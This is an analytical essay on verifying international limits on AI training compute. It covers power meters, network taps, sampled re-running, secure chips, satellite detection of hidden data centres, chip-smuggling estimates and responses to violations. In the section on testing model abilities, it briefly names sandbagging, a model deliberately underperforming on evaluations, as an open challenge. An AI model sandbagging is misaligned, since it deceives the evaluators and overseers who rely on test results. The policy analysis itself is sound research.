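Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much computing took place, because the energy used per operation varies and the same electricity use is consistent with very different amounts of work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on A100 chips to estimate how much hidden work a perfect power meter would fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure fell to about 6% when inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions. If that held for a site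 with 10,000 H100s, 6% of a year's peak capacity would still be nearly 20 times MIRI's cap.

These results are compatible with the 188 detections. Kimpson's monitor identifies the kind of work when the operator uses one of a few known disguises, while the 6% is a limit on quantity when the operator does everything the hardware might allow. A treaty partner who expects a serious attempt at cheating should plan for something closer to the second case, and so will want to examine the work itself.

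### Re-running a random sample

Inspectors can check an operator's declared work by repeating some of it and comparing the results. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum workable system. In this system, the operator declares its work, and inspectors check it with devices added to the existing data centre and with a separate cluster from which little information can leave.

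The process starts with network taps, devices on the cables that record what passes through. Copies of the data would expose secrets, so a tap can instead compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data changes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The operator keeps the data but cannot later substitute a different version, because the fingerprint would not match.

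Inspectors then choose entries from the log at random. For each one, the operator sends the original data to the separate cluster, which confirms the fingerprint, repeats the computation and reports whether the result is the same. The inspectors need access to the cables, but they never see the model.

Each state would suspect the other of tampering with the chips in that cluster, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing "a tall order". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a design meant to avoid the need for it. The design controls what information can enter and leave each part of the system, so that even a compromised chip could not leak data.

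The 10,000-chip site shows how many checks this would take. A run just above MIRI's cap uses 0.8% of the site's chip-hours in a year. To hide it, the operator must fill those hours in the log with work that never happened, so 0.8% of the entries are false. One random check has a 99.2% chance of missing them. If the checks are independent, the chance that n of them all miss is 0.992ⁿ, and the chance of catching the violation is:

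1 − 0.992ⁿ

At a site with 100,000 chips, the same run would take up 0.08% of the log, so inspectors would need about ten times as many checks.

| Checks in a year | Chance of catching the run, 10,000 chips | Chance of catching the run, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 8% |
| 300 | 91% | 21% |
| 500 | 98% | 33% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 91% |

Even 3,000 checks would cover only a tiny part of the logged work. If each entry covers one chip for one hour, the smaller site logs about 88 million entries a year, and 500 checks would repeat the work in about six of every million entries. In the earlier deterrence model, deterring the government that expected a decisive advantage required a detection probability of 0.83, and 300 checks at the smaller site would be enough to reach it.

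Inspectors must also detect the run in time. If 500 checks and the run are both spread evenly over the year, inspectors have a 50% chance of catching the run within about nine weeks, when it is roughly a sixth complete. An operator who instead used the whole site for three days would have to falsify every entry for those days, so checking any of those entries would expose the run.

These figures assume that re-running a false entry always exposes it. If it did so only half the time, 500 checks would catch the run about 86% of the time instead of 98%. The figures also assume that the log is complete, since sampling a log cannot find work that nobody entered. The taps and power meters are meant to make such omissions difficult. The method applies only to declared sites. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum draft on the same approach, treats undeclared sites as out of scope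 and suggests that solutions for them are more political than technical.

Honest operators could fail a check too. Two chips may give slightly different answers to the same calculation, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. If one accurate entry in a thousand failed to match, 500 checks a year would produce at least one false accusation in 39% of years. Inspectors can allow small differences, but larger allowances make cheating harder to detect. Baker and colleagues therefore discuss ways to make the computations exactly repeatable.

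### Secure chips, AI inspectors and staff

Inspectors could rely less on outside devices if the chips had trustworthy built-in security features. Nvidia's H100 already has a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that protects code and data even from the chip's owner. The chip can sign a statement identifying the code that ran there. In principle, such statements could show that a training run stayed below a limit, or that a specific safety test gave a certain result, without an inspector on site.

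*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the technology needs more research before it can serve this purpose. The state under inspection would own the chip and could spend as long as it liked attacking it in a laboratory. A United Nations scientific advisory board doubts that current protections would withstand every state. Each government would also have to trust the chip's supplier, and Beijing and Washington would each worry about hidden backdoors in the other country's designs. Baker and colleagues think that on-chip features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method, but that states might first have to replace insecure chips already in use.

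*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests attaching a second, secure processor to each existing chip, perhaps in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the work the operator declared. This may be a quicker route, since engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years.

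IFP describes an AI inspector that would protect secrets differently. A trusted AI system would examine sensitive information at the site and give only a minimal answer, such as "the agreement was not breached", and the inspectors would then wipe its memory. Such a system could check things that no meter can measure, such as whether the training data included virology research that both sides had agreed to leave out. But the two governments would have to trust the same AI system, and each would suspect the other of having influenced its answers. They would also be relying on AI, and the risk of AI misbehaving is one reason to want a treaty.

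Inspectors can interview engineers, and a treaty can protect and reward staff who report violations. Both methods are easier to deploy than any of these devices. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes almost ready to use, because they need no new technology and have precedents. They are less sure how well the programmes would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes a more confident prediction that both whistleblowing and interviews would be effective. Neither assessment is based on a test in a Chinese data centre, where an engineer might have much more to fear from speaking up than one in California.

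### Why abilities are harder to check than chips

Some proposed agreements would limit what AI models can do, regardless of how much computing power was used to build them. Dong's proposal for tests before release is one example. Inspectors would have to make sure they were testing the model the developer uses, not a weaker substitute. A trusted execution environment could help by confirming that the same model runs in the test and in service. The developer also would not want to hand over the model, and the testers would not want to reveal their questions, because the developer could train the model on them.

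Better hardware could solve those problems but would not make the tests reliable. Two people who count the same chips should get the same number, but a test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have asked in the wrong way, or it may have underperformed deliberately. Harack and colleagues list this last problem, known as sandbagging, among the open-ended challenges in evaluating models. Even a correct result can go out of date when someone gives the model new tools or trains it further.

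The United Nations board judged in 2025 that methods for understanding the inner workings of AI models were inadequate for verifying those models to other parties. MIRI wrote in March 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, though it thought evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed development.

A cap on training limits computing, which inspectors can measure, as a proxy for danger. It works only to the extent that more computing produces more dangerous models, and better algorithms weaken that connection. Baker and colleagues point out that proving a training run stayed below a set number of operations, or that a model scored below a set mark, does not show that the rule addresses the danger. Inspectors could confirm that China had fully complied with a cap that had made the world no safer.

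A government's concern about catastrophic risk matters more for rules about what models can do than for rules about chips. Developers know their own models best. A government that fears a dangerous ability has a reason to make them look for it and report what they find, while one that only wants to satisfy inspectors can stop looking once a model passes the agreed tests.

### How soon the methods could work

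The most detailed studies of AI verification are fairly hopeful, but each attaches conditions. Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They considered only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and describe six layers of checks: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. They found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but think that states could probably evade the layers based on chips and devices until research makes substantial progress. The layers are also only "largely independent". For example, taps and sensors both depend on trusted clusters to analyse what they record, so a flaw in the clusters' design could weaken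 both layers.

Harack and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification hard. They assumed that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. They still found that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology. States could already verify a joint project to which both sides contribute resources. Harack and colleagues think states cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but expect this to be possible after five years of serious effort. States would have to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked. Harack and colleagues also argue that research now would make future agreements cheaper and less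 risky.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. Inspectors who can count the chips themselves do not need chips that report their location, and a short look at an operator's code would make power readings much easier to interpret. The paper concludes that states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, although most of the methods it covers require years of research. However, relying on physical access would let foreign inspectors see much more, which a government worried about espionage may refuse.

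IFP is more pessimistic about the present. It says that none of the verification technologies is mature, that most of the promising ones have not become working prototypes, and that barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side, "by some optimistic measures". Governments that wanted a reliable agreement now would probably have to use intrusive or aggressive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting data centres down. IFP largely agrees with *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* on the facts, but the paper treats intrusive inspection as a reason for hope, while IFP treats it as a reason to develop better methods.

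The hopeful forecasts are in years of serious effort, and 50 people hardly amount to that, so the five years that Harack and colleagues estimated in July 2025 may not have started. IFP cites a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which AI will have automated over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. A five-year verification programme that began in 2027 would also finish in 2032. AI could speed up the verification research too, but people would still have to manufacture the devices, install them and let skilled attackers try to break them. Some experts doubt that more effort would be enough. The United Nations board reported estimates for verification hardware that states could use on each other, ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

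IFP wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry that would fund and coordinate the research. Access to hardware is a major bottleneck because one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. The consortium would provide shared test equipment and build a pilot data centre to test whether the separate devices work together at a reasonable cost. It would also run a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about how to use their own small clusters, then win prizes by cheating undetected or by proving that another team cheated. IFP also proposes programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and at the National Science Foundation. IFP's model is Project Vela, through which the United States learned to monitor Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most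 nuclear tests.

The contest addresses the main weakness in the evidence, which is that researchers have mostly tested their own devices against cheating they thought of themselves. Some outside testing has begun. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a test site where Lucid Computing has fitted verification devices to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200 chips. According to *Fides*, an open-source project to build a test version of one such tap, Amodo graded 17 engineering tasks that this approach requires and found only four active.

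Chinese experts would also have to accept the devices. In November, American, Chinese and other researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what the two countries could and could not verify together.

IFP warns that until verification technology improves, "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it. Inspectors can check a complete halt at a declared site fairly well today, because they can count the chips and confirm that the building draws almost no power. A cap is much harder to check, because the chips keep running and inspectors must show that almost none of the computation is forbidden. Nobody has yet shown that inspectors could do this at a large data centre if the host government were determined to deceive them.

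## What could stay hidden

Every check described so far starts from a government's declaration of its own sites, and a government that plans to break the agreement can leave one out. The other side then has to find that site through national technical means, which are satellites, intercepted communications and other ways for a state to watch another without its permission. A sensible cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected, so these tools may determine the overall chance of catching a violation.

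Wasil and colleagues compiled an early list of tools for finding secret data centres in 2024. Satellites and aircraft can detect a data centre's shape and heat, and insiders can report one. Analysts can also look for unexplained electricity use, unusual chip imports and large payments to suppliers. All of these methods have precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to plan inspections, and economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to check whether officials were exaggerating. In 2016 three whistleblowers exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, leading to a $415 million settlement. But none of this shows how likely these methods are to find a secret data centre.

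According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the nuclear agency's safeguards modelling aims for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. In the earlier deterrence model, a 90% chance of detection would make all four governments in the table comply. The published estimates for AI are much rougher, and few come close to 90%.

### Undeclared data centres

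Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat can reveal a data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can get before this stops working. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building that size. In the United States, only about 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a site with 100 has nothing distinctive on the outside.

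The best evidence for the 10 MW figure comes from software that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Four misses are also very few to generalise from. But nobody had deliberately hidden the sites above 10 MW, so the 100% success rate is not a good estimate of the chance of detecting a site that a cheating country has hidden.

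Electricity records have a similar limit. A utility would notice a data centre drawing 10 MW, and the centre's demand would barely change between day and night. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, so the load alone doesn't show that a site is running AI. Outsiders would also need the utility's data, which a hostile government won't hand over.

The number of sites to check grows quickly as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount because it misses some Chinese facilities. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use that much electricity. Inspectors could plausibly visit a thousand sites in a year or two, but they couldn't visit every business that uses more than 0.1 MW.

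Whether a site with 10,000 chips is small enough to ignore depends on the agreement. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to exceed three possible caps, assuming the same useful speed for the H100 as the earlier calculations. The lowest cap is MIRI's. Among the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one sets a cap of 10²⁵ and two set a cap of 10²⁷.

| H100s at hidden site | Approximate power | Visible cooling | Time to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP |
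|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Very large plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Unusual for the building | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Common on other buildings | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | Nothing distinctive | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |

A strict cap is therefore much harder to police outside declared sites. Under MIRI's cap, a site that satellites couldn't pick out could complete a forbidden run in less than a year. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, only a site with about 100,000 chips could do so quickly enough to matter. But the higher cap would also permit far more dangerous training in the open, so this isn't a decisive argument for it. A run just above 10²⁴ FLOP would also do little harm by itself, because developers had gone well past that size by 2025. The more worrying violation is a run far beyond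 the cap, which would take more chips or more time.

Deliberate hiding makes all of this less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody could completely rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They do not estimate the probability of finding one, because that depends on what intelligence agencies can do by combining all their sources. Baker and colleagues would combine satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspicious buildings, and would ask suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment where it went. They also suggest checking building plans, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a declared site cannot contain an undeclared room. They expect inspectors to have difficulty detecting well-hidden sites run in strict secrecy.

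The people who build, supply and run a hidden site may be the best source of information about it, since any of them may talk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human intelligence, which includes spies, leaks and interviews, as highly feasible within a year. Smaller sites employ fewer people, though, so human intelligence is less useful for finding them, as is visible evidence.

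A secret project is more likely to be discovered the longer it lasts. If it has a 10% chance of leaking each year, it has a 41% chance of leaking within five years. But the table shows that a site with 10,000 chips could exceed MIRI's cap three days after it starts work, so a leak may come too late to prevent this unless it happens while the site is still under construction.

American agencies do not seem ready for this job. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says in *Wuhan's AI Development* that the sudden success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 showed that the United States and its allies lacked a reliable system for tracking China's AI progress. IFP wants intelligence agencies to track large concentrations of foreign chips much as they track material for nuclear weapons, and to bring their experts on Chinese technology together in one unit. It expects the agencies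 to do much of the checking if the United States and China make a deal before better devices are ready.

China would also have to search for hidden data centres in America. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI maps American sites from public information and satellite images. Epoch AI warns that some sites are so obscure that no news report or database mentions them, and that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. Even when it has analysed a site perfectly, it may not know who is using the chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because company publications are not enough. Beijing could use the same images, but it could mistake an American company's commercial secrecy for government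 deception.

### Chips missing from the count

A hidden data centre needs chips, and few companies can make them. The United Nations advisory board estimates that TSMC alone makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. An inspectorate could therefore count the chips factories have produced and subtract those it has located to see how many are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten think states could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If they did, hidden stocks could not grow after the agreement began, and inspectors would only have to find chips already in circulation.

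Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced chips in its data to the companies that own them. The remaining 4.5 million include about 1.1 million that Epoch AI attributes to China without naming an owner. Researchers could probably trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but only if the known owners declare all their chips. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are, and Epoch AI's map of large data centres covers only about 15% of the total.

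The same percentage error would hide far more American compute than Chinese compute, because American companies own much more of the world's total. If the world has the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, hiding 1% of the American stock would conceal about 120,000 of them, compared with about 9,000 for the Chinese stock. Beijing would therefore need a much more accurate count of American chips than Washington would need of Chinese ones.

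China's stock is also harder to count because many of its chips arrived illegally. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of China's total compute.

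Epoch AI got this figure by combining two estimates, one based on exports and the other on sales inside China. For exports, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total for false allegations and for chips that may never have reached China, and increased it for unreported smuggling, which gave about 530,000. For sales inside China, it multiplied the number of dealers that journalists had found by the amounts that dealers seemed to sell, which gave about 700,000.

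Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. Epoch AI reports that researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) judged the trade large enough to significantly undermine export controls. Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

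To estimate total diversion from the reported cases, Epoch AI had to assume what share of the diverted compute had come to light. Its middle value was 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the chance of detection were 25%, none of the four governments in the earlier deterrence table would comply. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* multiplies the rate of secret attempts by the chance of missing each one. By this method, if a government makes one attempt every five years, inspectors would miss an average of 0.2 attempts in a decade with a 90% detection rate and 1.5 with a 25% rate.

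However, the 25% is an assumption about smuggling and can't be applied directly to a treaty. It may be too high, because it includes cases that were discovered late. Catching a repeat smuggler reveals earlier shipments, which helps to estimate the total but doesn't stop those chips from reaching China. The figure may also be too low, because Epoch AI relies on public sources. In the largest case, involving servers worth $2.5 billion, American officials held up shipments to the suspected buyer long before an indictment made the allegations public.

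Selling these chips is legal inside China, so Washington has had to enforce its controls without Beijing's help. Under a treaty, Beijing would have to account for the chips, and inspectors could ask to see them. Most smuggled chips probably aren't in secret government facilities anyway, since dealers sell them on an open market. The 660,000 is therefore an estimate of the chips missing from American records, not of the chips Beijing would hide.

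The uncertainty in the estimate may be the bigger problem. Suppose China signed an agreement and declared 290,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. That would match the low end of Epoch AI's range and might be true. But if the high end were correct, about 1.3 million would still be missing, and those could exceed MIRI's cap in about half an hour. An American official who had only the smuggling estimates could not tell which was the case.

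Investigators can narrow the range, but their methods are better at proving that a smuggling route exists than at measuring how much passes through it. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese procurement records and found universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together, these are worth less than 1% of the largest alleged smuggling case. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports that American authorities have also put location trackers in some suspicious shipments, but this doesn't help them find smuggled chips in shipments they don't suspect.

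Chips that China makes itself will leave fewer records abroad. Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told a US House committee in April 2026 that China is trying to bring nearly every part of the supply chain home. For now, it makes relatively few AI chips. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that the only critical resource in which China meaningfully lagged was compute, specifically the ability to manufacture AI chips at the scale it needs. IFP estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI computing power.

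American inspectors would still need access to Chinese chip factories, because a known factory could report fewer chips than it makes. Secret factories are a smaller worry today. Koopmanschap and Barten think the plants needed for frontier chips are too large and complex to build covertly, and that this will probably remain true for the next few years. They propose halting production at any factory that inspectors could not track. The later an agreement is reached, the more of China's chip stock will come from Chinese factories, and the less the United States will learn about that stock by counting exports.

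Some of the compute that China uses is in other countries. IFP cites chip rentals abroad as one reason why the American advantage in access to compute is only about tenfold, far smaller than the advantage in production. The White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, China's best model in August 2026, on Nvidia chips it rented in Thailand. American export controls generally permitted such rentals when Epoch AI published its smuggling estimate in April 2026. An inventory limited to American and Chinese territory would miss these chips.

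*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that sets out Plan A, gives the most direct estimate of what China could hide. A reader quotes it in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and both governments acted competently, China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. With a world stock of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, that is between 17,000 and 240,000. The project expects the stock to grow greatly before the deal, so its median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the United States detects the site later.

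This judgement comes from advocates of the deal, who say that members of their team had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain. It also sets a high bar for evidence, since American officials might have strong suspicions well before they had unambiguous proof. Still, even these advocates expect that China could hide a nontrivial project. They are relying on the project being too small to win, rather than on finding every chip.

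### Progress that needs few chips

Whether a hidden project is too small to be dangerous depends on how efficiently it uses its chips. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing, and IFP thinks training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, which would occupy 100,000 H100s for 29 days. At IFP's rate, a hidden site could train it in the same time with 10,000 H100s after one year and 1,000, or 1% of the original number, after two. Each year moves the project down one row in the earlier table, and after two years it is too small for satellites to detect reliably.

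By then the run would also take only 10²⁴ FLOP, which is MIRI's cap. A few months later, it would be legal at a declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a threshold must fall over time to keep covering the same abilities, but lowering it forces inspectors to look for smaller sites. Better chips add to the difficulty if a hidden site can obtain them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a yearly improvement of about 1.6 times in chips' work per watt. At that rate, a site that needs 10 MW today could do the same work with 1 MW in about five years.

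The tenfold figure overstates the total saving in compute. It measures the saving in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, but some of that saving comes from improvements in later stages. A model may need less pre-training because developers give it more reinforcement learning or let it compute for longer before it answers, and both techniques also use chips. The figure also comes from a period when companies were using enormous amounts of compute for research. IFP reports that leading companies now use more compute to develop their next models than to serve the public. An agreement that froze large experiments would probably slow the gains, although nobody knows by how much.

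A secret project could find the better methods itself, but with few chips it could run few experiments. It could more easily copy them from published papers, leaked code or the models that foreign companies sell. Chhabra warns that Chinese developers already use distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Chan describes Chinese companies turning to better algorithms and engineering because American export controls leave them short of chips. Limits on hardware can therefore push developers towards methods that need less of it.

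Developers still need chips, however. If the White House is right about the chips in Thailand, Kimi K3 is evidence that Chinese developers cannot manage without the best hardware. Moonshot AI would have rented those chips because efficiency alone was not enough. A government that wants to match the best models still needs a great deal of compute, because the leading developers also benefit from better algorithms.

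Slower research would buy inspectors time. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the number of years before 1% of the original compute is enough is:

log(100) / log(g)

Hidden projects would stay harmless for two years with a tenfold improvement each year, 4.2 years with a threefold improvement, and 11.4 years with an improvement of 1.5 times. Cutting the rate of progress to a third or less would therefore keep them harmless for longer than a modest improvement in satellites would. Halving the smallest site that satellites can find, from 10,000 H100s to 5,000, adds less than four months at the tenfold rate.

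This is why some proposals restrict research as well as chips. MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would halt research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The AI Futures Project would let the world's stock of chips keep growing but tightly limit progress in algorithms. One of its researchers explains in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* that new algorithms would spread to covert projects, whereas new chips in monitored data centres would not. A larger legitimate stock of chips also makes a secret project smaller by comparison.

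The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the plan has its own weakness. The researcher Tom Davidson calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because, if the agreement collapsed, governments could quickly turn all of them to the research they had held back. Another reader asks what would prevent a secret project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms. Inspectors could do little to prevent this and would have to rely on a small project working slowly.

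Research limits are also much harder to check than limits on chips. A promising idea may start with a few people and a small experiment that would be legal for other purposes. Large experiments leave traces in the records of declared data centres, but inspectors would have to see more of a company's secrets to understand what an experiment was for. Otherwise they would have to rely on insiders reporting forbidden work, or on intelligence agencies noticing that a group of well-known researchers had stopped publishing or had moved to an unfamiliar employer. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include monitoring where researchers work.

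A state that thinks the forbidden research could end in disaster may restrain its own scientists even when no inspector is watching, but one that regards the danger as an American invention has little reason to. Because chip limits cannot hold for long without limits on research, China's sincerity still matters, even though better verification was meant to make it irrelevant.

### Whether there is anything to count

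In 1922 the leading naval powers agreed to limit their battleships by tonnage. A battleship is hard to build in secret, and its weight is a good indication of its power. Critics of an AI treaty argue that nothing in AI is as hard to hide or as easy to measure. Dodge and Hochberg say that governments make a "category error" when they treat AI as a weapon that arms control can count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help to design a protein, with "no inspectable change in inventory". In their view, the real competition is over computing hours, engineering talent, electricity and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and inspections or ceilings cannot limit any of them.

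They are right about weights and talent. A trained model is a file that someone can copy, and counting engineers would reveal little about what the engineers know. But they overstate the difficulty of tracking computing hours, which inspectors can at least partly account for at declared sites, and electricity, which is easy to measure at a known site. They also want the United States to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them away from China, which would require officials to track much of the same hardware that a treaty would.

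Dodge and Hochberg have a reasonable answer to this, since they do not claim that today's export controls work well. They point to three men whom Singapore charged in 2025 over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and to Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. An export control can also tolerate leaks that a treaty cannot. A control that lets through 10% of the chips China wants has still denied it the other 90%, whereas 10% of China's chips may be enough for an entire secret project if they escape a treaty's count.

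Cooperation advocates correctly reply that the most advanced projects still need large, visible inputs. A site with 100,000 H100s uses about as much electricity as a small city, and its chips come from a supply chain with very few producers. The largest projects are also getting bigger. IFP cites a projection that a single training run could need 4 to 14 gigawatts by 2030, at least 30 times the power of that site. Foreign governments would notice anyone building a project that large.

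But that projection describes a race in which a developer must keep up with rivals who are also adding chips. Under a pause, a secret project only has to pass the level where everyone else stopped, and the compute this takes falls every year that research continues. Battleship designs also improved in the 1920s, but they did not cut the steel a ship needed by 90% each year. The advocates' reply is therefore strongest before an agreement exists and weakens as the agreement ages.

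A project capable of breaking through could quickly become too small for satellites to detect reliably. Suppose it would need 130 MW on the day a pause begins. If efficiency improved tenfold each year without better chips, the project would fall below the 10 MW detection threshold after a little over 13 months. If limits on research held the improvement to threefold a year, this would take about two years and four months, and at 1.5 times a year it would take more than six years. Inspectors would have the same amount of time to find the chips that went missing before the agreement began.

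## What happens after a violation is found

In 1961, when governments were debating how to detect secret nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé asked what would happen after somebody detected one. Iklé argued that a government considering cheating will go ahead if it believes it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Even inspectors who find every violation won't deter a government that doesn't expect to suffer for cheating. So verification can replace trust only if the other parties have enough time to respond, and their response leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied.

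Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, distinguished four possible consequences of a violation. World opinion may turn against the violator, and the injured country may react politically. The injured country may also take military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, or go further. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He also doubted that restoring the old situation would deter anyone, because a cheat gains if the violation goes unnoticed and only returns to the starting point if it is detected, which he called "heads you lose, tails we're even". Going further would deter better, but the injured country would have to spend more on defence and risk a fiercer arms race. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, compares Iklé's argument with the next forty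 years of arms control.

Under a cap on training runs, restoring the old situation means the other side resumes development. A government that expects to do as well in the resulting race as under the agreement loses nothing when inspectors catch it, and in the earlier deterrence model the detection probability needed to stop it rises to 1. A secret project could create that expectation by giving the government a head start.

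### What the injured side could do

The United States could resume development fairly easily. Legislatures in the 1930s had to vote money for battleships, whereas AI companies would mostly need permission to spend their own. But as Gan's model showed, the threat to resume is weaker if Washington thinks a race would be catastrophic.

China would find it harder to make this threat. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and trains in secret for six months before China can restart. China would then resume 14 months behind, which would hardly worry an American government that wanted a bigger lead. Beijing would need another way to respond. If it doubts that it has one, it has a reason to cheat first or not to sign.

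Economic sanctions are slower. Iklé thought they would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and that the injured country might lose interest once other policies seemed more important. Roberts reports that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with pushing North Korea's leaders towards the decisions the United States wanted during the nuclear crisis of the 1990s. But by 2001 neither North Korea nor Iraq had returned to full compliance, and Roberts knew of few cases of a violator returning to compliance without a change of regime.

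Sanctions also require partners who believe the evidence and care about the violation. Many American allies stopped trusting Washington's evidence after the Reagan administration failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Even governments that accept the evidence may not feel threatened. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and that East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's.

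Cutting off chips would target the violation more directly, but the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China and can't threaten to impose restrictions that are already in place. The threat would be stronger if the agreement had first relaxed those controls, because China would then have supplies to lose. Washington would also need help from the Netherlands and Taiwan, where the key manufacturers are. Even a complete cut-off would leave a secret project with the chips it already has, so it would matter more in a long race than in a six-month breakout.

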